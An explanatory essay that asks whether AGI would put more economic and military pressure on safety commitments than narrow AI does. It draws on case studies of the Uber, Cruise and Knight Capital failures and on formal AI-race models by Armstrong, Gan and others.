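# Whether AGI would put more economic and military pressure on safety commitments than narrow AI does

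## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and some governments, promise to test a system before release, restrict who may use it, delay it if the tests go badly, or withhold it altogether. Keeping these safety promises takes time and money, and a competitor that promises less may get ahead. Many writers on AI risk hold that the temptation to cut corners grows with the power and value of the system, so a system able to do most human intellectual work would put more pressure on safety promises than one that recognises voices or steers a car. The opposing view is that a more dangerous system gives its developer more reason for care and governments more reason to supervise.

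The claim is that the same developers and states, under the same institutions, would have more reason to weaken safety measures for a general system than for a narrow one. A fair test therefore has to hold the developers, states and institutions constant. For example, an AI laboratory might test its products less thoroughly than a drug company does. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the most likely explanation is that older industries pay more of the cost of their own safety failures. This difference would not be evidence about the effect of generality, because the institutions differ along with the technology.

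### Narrow, general and in between

A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain, such as driving a car or detecting fraud. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but writers disagree about which people, which work and how to measure the match. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems for breadth across abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human cognition, each weighted at 10%, and places AGI at the top of the scale.

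A dispute in September 2026 showed how little these definitions help in deciding whether a given model is AGI. On 3 September OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates a computer, writes software and carries out long office tasks with little supervision. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He also said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two points of Marcus's own ten-point definition. Both remarks appear in Business Today's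 *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6 Astra* (2026).

The most careful statement came from ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that a player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scores 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which carries forward only the notes Astra saves. The foundation called the model a step change but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the puzzles, it had said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it pointed out that the puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system could meet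 the definition in OpenAI's Charter but not this one, or the reverse.

Astra's other results were uneven. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, in Business Standard, lists 100% on a test of building working attacks on software, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The tests don't share a common scale, so the gaps mean less than they seem to, but they do suggest that a model can be very strong in one field and mediocre in another.

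Because no agreed line separates narrow AI from AGI, the more useful version of the claim is that the reason to weaken safety measures grows as systems do more kinds of work at a higher level. Breadth is also different from power. OpenAI restricts Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of vetted users, and those capabilities would be valuable to an attacker even if the model could do nothing else. A narrow weapon might therefore tempt a state more than a broad but mediocre assistant. Attributing the pressure to generality requires showing that breadth itself adds to it, for instance because one system can earn money in every industry at once.

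### Commitments and pressure

A safety commitment is a stated promise, whether voluntary, contractual or legal, to test, limit, delay or withhold a system. The closest concept in the early literature is what Askell and colleagues call responsible development: testing a system's safety and security while building it, evaluating its social impact before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Responsible development is a practice, and a safety commitment is a promise to follow it. A developer can therefore retreat either by rewriting the promise in public, which leaves a record, or by keeping the wording and doing the testing faster and less well.

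Pressure here means what a developer or state would itself gain by weakening a safety measure, minus what it would lose. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the developer, through lawsuits, lost customers, regulation or its own people's conscience.

The pressure on a developer is also distinct from how the developer behaves. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they say they do not believe this. The assumption gives them something close to a worst case, because other motives usually favour care. Those motives may lead a developer to keep its safety commitments even under heavy pressure. A developer may also cut safety work without any pressure because it has misjudged the danger, so a broken promise is weak evidence of pressure until someone has ruled out overconfidence.

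### Where the claim comes from

The claim took its modern form in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams that compete to build the first AI and can each finish sooner by skimping on precautions. They assume that the first AI will be "very powerful and transformative", which gives each team its motive to finish first. They add that the model fits other technological races in which the first to arrive gains a large advantage. Generality therefore matters to their argument only because they expect a general system to bring that kind of advantage.

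Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the same institute, added states to the analysis. He says the defining feature of a technology race is a large gain from relative advantage, and that competitors for such a gain "will be pressured to choose a sub-optimal level of caution". He treats economic and military stakes as different in kind. Once AI confers a strategic military benefit, he expects the logic of international security to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations. He too avoids tying the argument to generality, and uses "advanced AI" for systems much more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether broad or narrow.

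The same agenda also contains the beginnings of the opposing argument. Dafoe conjectures that two states will cooperate more readily when both see great risks in failing to, and that AI could be unusually promising in this respect if governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence. He is less hopeful about other conditions for cooperation, such as whether each side could check that the other complies.

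Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies and tied it more closely to general systems. They expect irreversible or catastrophic failures to become more likely as AI grows more capable and general, because people will rely on it in more domains, including ones where failure does more harm. They also consider that a general system might arrive in a sudden leap, equal to many years of ordinary progress. A company with such a system might care little about how customers or the courts react. But they concede that moving first may bring no advantage in AI, and they say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios in which it does.

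The idea then spread faster than research into when it holds. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft paper, said the conditions that make a "race to the bottom" between states more or less severe were still inadequately studied. In a recent version of the claim, Rendall and colleagues argue that the prospect of global dominance through AGI could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. They complain that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, but they also doubt that the United States and China are racing yet.

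The large prize is a premise in each of these works. It is plausible, but it is not enough on its own to establish the conclusion, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Two stakes

The rule below is a deliberate simplification, with fictitious figures, and is not a result from the literature. A developer cuts a safety measure when

(gain in chance of winning × prize) > (rise in accident risk × its own loss).

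The prize is the difference in value between winning the race and losing it, so fear of a rival's victory raises it just as hope of one's own does. The prize is smaller than the technology's total value, often much smaller, because it includes only the contested share, the part that depends on who arrives first. It excludes any gains that everybody would receive no matter who built the system. The own loss is what the developer itself would lose in an accident. For a state, both stakes would include security and lives as well as money.

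In this example, a company could skip a round of testing, which would raise its chance of winning by 2 percentage points and the risk of a serious accident by 1 point. The first row of the table describes a modest product, and the other rows change only the stakes.

| Case | Prize | Own loss | Expected gain from cutting | Expected loss from cutting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.2bn | $1bn | $4m | $10m | Keeps the measure |
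| Both stakes × 100 | $20bn | $100bn | $400m | $1bn | Keeps the measure |
| Prize × 1,000, loss × 100 | $200bn | $100bn | $4bn | $1bn | Cuts the measure |

In the second row, the stakes are a hundred times larger and the decision is the same. If anything, the company has more reason to keep testing, because cutting would now cost it a net $600 million, up from $6 million. Armstrong and colleagues also leave scale out of their model, by fixing the value of success at 1 and of disaster at 0. The decision changes in the third row because the ratio of the prize to the company's own loss rises to 2, from 0.2 in the first two rows. With these probabilities, the company cuts testing once the prize exceeds half of its own loss. Starting from the first row, if the loss grows a hundredfold, the prize has to grow more than 250-fold before the company cuts testing.

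So the claim depends on whether the prize or the possible loss grows faster as systems become more general. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that a company cannot lose more than it can pay, and may therefore give too little weight to the very worst accidents. This is one reason to expect the prize to grow faster. Suppose the company in the third row is worth $20 billion. An accident may do $100 billion of damage, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so any prize above $10 billion is now enough to make it cut back on safety. On the other hand, bankruptcy does not limit the loss from an accident that kills the developer's own staff and owners. If they believe such an accident could happen, their loss may outgrow any prize.

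Generality could also change the probabilities. A system that does many things needs more testing, so skipping tests may save more time. If this raised the gain in the chance of winning from 2 percentage points to 6, the company in the first row would expect to gain $12 million and lose $10 million, so it would cut the safety measure even with the same stakes. But the skipped tests might also have caught more problems. If the increase in accident risk tripled too, the company would keep the measure, as before.

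### What has to be true

The claim depends on safety work slowing a developer down, which the arithmetic takes for granted. Where safety work also makes a product work or sell better, cutting it gains little, and competition over narrow systems can show how often that happens. The rule also assumes that rivals don't respond. If one company's cut leads all the others to make the same cut, nobody's chance of winning improves and all of them run the extra risk, which is why the formal models treat safety as a game between competitors.

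For AGI to add more pressure than narrow AI, the rewards must be large and go to whoever develops it first. A lead that rivals can erase within months is worth far less than one that lasts, and if businesses adopt a general system slowly, its developer may earn little before others catch up. For states, the pressure depends on whether a lead in AI would give them a military advantage that opponents could not counter. Armed forces may also demand more testing from developers if they want reliable tools, or less if they want fewer restrictions.

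The claim also requires that the loss competitors expect to bear from an accident grow more slowly than the prize. That expected loss depends on both the actual danger and what they believe about it. A fair comparison of AGI and narrow AI holds institutions fixed, but governments may respond to stronger systems with stricter oversight. This would raise the penalty for cutting corners, so developers could face less pressure than the comparison implies. The most direct evidence available is how developers have behaved since their models became powerful, although a company can drop a safety commitment for reasons other than a race.

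## How competition affects the safety of narrow AI systems

Companies that sell narrow AI already compete with each other, and they have reasons both to cut safety work and to keep doing it. Any extra pressure from a general system would add to these existing incentives.

### What makes safety worth paying for

Askell and colleagues name three forces that can make safety worth its cost to a company that cares only about profit: customers, liability law and regulation. Customers reward safety if they can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, either before they buy or by watching what goes wrong afterwards. Liability law deals with harm to people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, but it works only if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. Regulators can forbid a practice before anyone gets hurt, but only if they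 understand the technology well enough to measure the danger and can act in time.

These forces therefore work best when harm is visible, is clearly caused by one company, and costs less than that company owns. Even narrow AI often fails to meet these conditions. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for faults, and its developer may not be able to predict them. The people harmed are often not the customers. For example, when a court buys software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, the defendant suffers from its errors. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition for a similar reason. Askell and colleagues explain that if nobody can hold a company liable for misuse, preventing it may cost the company more than it gets back.

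A company that was certain to be first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile, but competition from a close rival would lead it to spend less. How far companies can cut safety spending depends on how much pressure those three groups apply. If the pressure is weak, companies could keep cutting until winning was barely worth the risk.

### Uber's test car

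On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and it ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the crash.

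Uber had removed two safeguards that might have saved the woman. Volvo, which made the car, fits automatic emergency braking as standard, but Uber's setup turned it off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

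The smaller crew is the best evidence of competitive pressure in this case. Uber told investigators that using one operator instead of two let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's task simple enough for one operator to do both jobs. More cars on the road meant more test data, and several dozen developers were testing automated vehicles in the United States by 2019. But the NTSB did not establish that Uber was rushing to beat competitors. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber may have neglected these precautions because it was in a rush,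 or because it had never thought hard about safety.

The victim was not a customer, so she could not have chosen a safer product. Uber lost nine months of road testing. It stopped its tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended them too, although the state had never required developers to apply for permission to test. When Uber resumed in December, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Its engineers had dealt with the radar problem by changing the frequency of their own radars. This suggests that Uber could have kept the emergency braking on from the start, but did not consider it worth the effort until after the death.

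### Cruise's permit

Honest reporting to regulators failed as a safeguard at Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than a hundred of its employees had been told about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but nobody pointed it out. In three of those meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their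 car for the first collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. A safety recall, mass layoffs and a change of management followed. Cruise also faced a fine of up to $1.5 million and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024), but losing the permit hurt far more because the company couldn't run its driverless taxis in its home city without one. GM, Cruise's owner, publicly blamed poor leadership and hoped the admission would help get its cars back on the road, as Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*.

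There is less evidence of competitive pressure in Cruise's case than in Uber's. GM had told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible", though it also said that safety would set the pace. Cruise was considering expanding to several American cities, Japan and Dubai. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead officials. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observed that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. If GM had pushed Cruise to expand quickly, the report might not have shown it.

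### Knight Capital's servers

Knight Capital, a trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. Its software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but it did one job very fast with little human supervision, so the case is a fair guide to the risks of narrow automation. Knight updated the software so that its customers could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had approved the programme only on 3 July.

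According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The new orders then triggered the old code, and the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled customers' requests. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. In about 45 minutes, 212 orders became 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

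The start date gave Knight a deadline, and a broker that missed it might have lost business to one that was ready. This is an inference, because the SEC did not find that Knight had rushed.

Unlike Uber, Knight suffered most of the harm itself. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm the July after the loss. The error gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. The SEC's $12 million fine came more than fourteen months after the error and was less than 3% of the loss.

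Knight had a strong financial reason to be careful, and a federal rule already required firms like it to control this kind of risk. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented the disaster. Knight had also been warned in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems had similar ones. Knight most likely misjudged the danger, and making companies pay for their own accidents does not correct that kind of error.

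### How a general system would differ

These accidents happened without a prize as large as the one people expect from AGI. Companies can therefore be tempted into weak safety practices without AGI, and the claim can only be that AGI would tempt them more. The cases don't show how common the problem is, because they are known only because something went wrong. Cruise, for instance, said its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian. Investigators also didn't show in any of the cases that a safeguard was missing because of a rival. All three cases are commercial, and armed forces that buy narrow systems may have other reasons for haste or caution.

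Liability is the force most likely to weaken. As an invented example, suppose a company owns $2 billion, and a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would do $2 billion of damage, the measure prevents an expected $10 million of damage a year, all of which the company would have to pay for. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage, the measure prevents an expected $500 million a year but still saves the company only $10 million, because the company can't lose more than the $2 billion it owns. It would reject the measure at a cost of $50 million a year, even though the measure would prevent ten times that much expected damage. It would also gain nothing from a measure that reduced the accident's damage from $100 billion to $10 billion, since either would bankrupt it. Insurance is only a partial solution, as Askell and colleagues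 note, because a large enough disaster would also exceed what insurers can cover. A developer with a valuable general system would have more to lose than this company, so the problem gets worse only if the possible damage grows faster than the developer's wealth.

Harm from a general system would also be harder to trace. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because it happened on one road and one company's car had recorded it. When a general system causes damage inside a customer's business, the fault may lie with the developer, the customer who adapted the system or the person who gave it instructions. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, have no single responsible party.

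A general system would also do work that nobody had tested, because customers would find new uses for it, so its developer couldn't list the hazards the way Uber could. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the NTSB could fairly say that the company should have planned for them.

Regulators could stop Uber and Cruise quickly because their cars needed public roads. They have no similar control over a model that customers reach over the internet, except where recent AI laws provide it. Switching off such a model would also disrupt every business that relied on it, which might make officials slower to act.

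Other pressures to make the system safe would grow. If one system serves every industry, a failure in one industry could cost the developer sales in all the others. More of the people harmed would be the developer's own customers, which would give it more reason to prevent harm, although Askell and colleagues warn that companies may still give harm to their customers too little weight. Large businesses could afford to test the system themselves before relying on it. Official scrutiny can also grow as a technology spreads. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had no federal safety standards for automated driving. In January 2026 the agency opened an evaluation of a collision in which a Waymo automated car left a student with minor injuries, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

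Customers readily notice frequent faults, but they learn much less about a failure that might happen once in ten years, which is also the kind most likely to cause more damage than the developer could pay for. A general system could therefore be more dependable than a narrow one in everyday use, while its developer has less reason to guard against a rare disaster.

The time available to learn from accidents also matters. Uber took nine months to return to the road with its safeguards restored, and the SEC took more than fourteen to penalise Knight. Such delays are tolerable when companies compete for decades and each accident can change how they build the next product. If AGI arrived suddenly and gave its developer a large lead, the lesson might come too late to affect the race. Askell and colleagues expect that rules set in advance, by the industry or by international bodies, would then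 do more for safety than customers and courts.

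## How a larger prize changes the choice between speed and safety

The simple rule for when a company cuts a safety measure assumes that its rivals don't respond. Formal models of AI races don't make this assumption. Their solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, so precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

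A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it hurts to lose to a rival. With e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and with e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

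s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because a wide range of capability means that skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping. When μ is close to 0, even a tiny cut can win the race, and the teams end up taking no precautions at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table shows the chance of a disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

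| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. If the two are close, the leader has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

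More teams also usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Then only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states and allow for luck, so that a state with a lower score can still win. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they turn out to be close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They cite Einstein's later remark that he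 would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

They also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. This finding is more relevant to general AI than the results about information are, because a lead in building a general system may or may not decide who profits from it.

### Multiplying the payoffs

When the prize and the loss grow by the same factor, a single company makes the same choice as before, and so do the teams in the Armstrong model. If every payoff rises a thousandfold, the gain from cutting safety becomes 1,000 × εse/μ and the loss becomes 1,000 × ε/n. The factor of 1,000 cancels out, so the teams choose the same level of safety.

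Enmity is what changes their behaviour, and it is easier to interpret in money. If a team receives W when it wins, L when a rival succeeds and D in a disaster, then

e = (W − L)/(W − D).

The table applies this formula to five teams that know nobody's capability, again with μ = 2. The sums of money are fictitious.

| Case | Win (W) | Rival succeeds (L) | Disaster (D) | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
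|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10bn | $8bn | $0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| All payoffs × 100 | $1,000bn | $800bn | $0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Only the winner's payoff × 4 | $40bn | $8bn | $0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| The same, with a costly disaster | $40bn | $8bn | −$120bn | 0.2 | 0% |

Quadrupling only the winner's payoff raises the risk from zero to 50%. In the last row, a disaster also costs each team $120 billion, and all five teams return to complete safety. As with a single company, the effect of AGI depends on whether the prize or the loss grows faster.

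There is also a limit to how much a larger prize can raise the risk. Enmity can't exceed 1 unless a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Once losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, making the prize ten times larger hardly changes the risk. In the third row, the risk would approach but never exceed 60% as the winner's payoff grew.

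*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same reasoning to argue that a Windfall Clause could make the race safer. Under such a clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, developers promise in advance to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner has to give away half, and every firm values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar of its own profit. The donation makes a win worth less to the winner and more to the losers, so enmity falls to 56% of what it was. In the third row of the table, this would cut the risk from 50% to 10%.

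Bova and colleagues find that firms often benefit from signing the clause, especially when the race is dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only if all competitors sign, to get everybody to join. The weak point is enforcement, because a winner with that much money might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

### How much danger is worth a month's delay

A larger prize might also lead developers to go faster without cutting safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice. The model follows competing labs through a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab splits its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Safety research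 gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses a share for capability research that stays the same throughout.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Some of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and some from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both. A slower lab spends more months at each level of danger, but it knows more about safety when it reaches that level. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

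A lab that considers delaying by a month has to weigh the reduction in danger against what it would lose. The calculation uses five quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- V is the value of a month, or how much the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every lab arrived a month later.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth for each month a lab has to wait for it.
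- κ is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by exp(κ).
- π is the contested share of the industry's total value. If the winner gets a prize Π, and each lab's business is worth B whether it wins or loses, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

If only one lab delays, it reduces the industry's hazard by V/N, because each lab contributes an equal part of the danger. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy what every lab owns, so this reduction raises the lab's expected payoff by a fraction V/N. The delay also has two costs. Waiting a month reduces the payoff by a fraction r. The lab also falls behind N − 1 rivals, which lowers its chance of winning, and this costs it a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

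V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle, which is the minimum amount a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a racing lab will accept the delay. The discount rate is multiplied by N because the lab counts only one Nth of the danger it would remove. The second term is the effect of the prize.

Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075. A lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals would then have a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. The table shows what happens as the contested share grows. Gan states only the 8.3% hurdle, and the other two follow from his formula.

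| Contested share π | Prize compared with B | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Equal | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| 0.50 | 3 times | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 9 times | 12% | 95% | 81.4% |

The last increase in risk is small because the labs can't go any faster. Safety research takes 5% of their computing power, so capability research can take at most 95%, which would leave none for customers. Real companies would be unlikely to go that far, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs.

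Here too, if Π and B both grow a hundredfold, π stays the same and so does the hurdle. The contested share also matters only in combination with κ. Halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start has the same effect as halving the contested share, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%. A general system could therefore be worth far more than a narrow one and still put little extra pressure on developers, if arriving first had little effect on who profited from it.

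### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If a common rule limited every lab at once, a delay would not put any lab behind the others. Gan assumes that the rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it accounts for all the danger. A month's delay would then be worthwhile for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%, one thirty-third of what a racing lab requires. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

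One lab acting alone would achieve much less. If it slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. The rivals would slow down because their better odds of winning give them more to lose in a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, they might speed up instead.

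The common rule, however, would nearly stop capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, so most of the benefit depends on governments or companies keeping the rule in force for much longer.

Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from each lab's neglect of the harm it would do to the others. The prize raises the risk much more when labs also ignore most of the danger they create. If a head start no longer improved a lab's odds, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the probability would already have fallen to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize would then close only 39%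 of the original gap. The two estimates of the prize's share average 65%.

Publishing every finding immediately would remove both problems, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance all of them equally. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can use what they publish.

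Several of the model's inputs are guesses, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. He takes the 18-month takeoff period, the three companies and the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. The 75% therefore isn't evidence that real labs are racing or that they face such a danger.

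The results also depend on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25% and refits κ, the hurdle falls to 1.7%. The common rule would then reduce the probability by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points, and the prize would account for 44% of the gap on average. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, the labs would go faster than Gan assumes even if early arrival brought no prize, because each would ignore two thirds of an already small danger. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the danger is that low, a large prize isn't needed to explain why labs would hurry.

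A longer takeoff period makes less difference. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed and κ stays the same, the probability of catastrophe under racing is 66%. For periods shorter than about 13 months, Gan can't find any κ that makes labs choose the assumed 50%, but with the original κ, labs race as fast as they can.

Gan's model fixes the amount of safety work, which is its most important limitation for judging safety commitments. Labs in the model can't cut tests to get ahead, so it applies to promises to slow down or delay, but much less to promises to test. If the labs could choose how much safety research to do, they would do more, because computing power spent on customers earns them nothing in the model. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all of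 its output.

### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety reduces the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once a firm reaches AGI. In Gan's main example, each lab has its own computing power, so adding labs doesn't reduce the resources of each. The probability of catastrophe still rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

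Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, which appears to mean a number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win.

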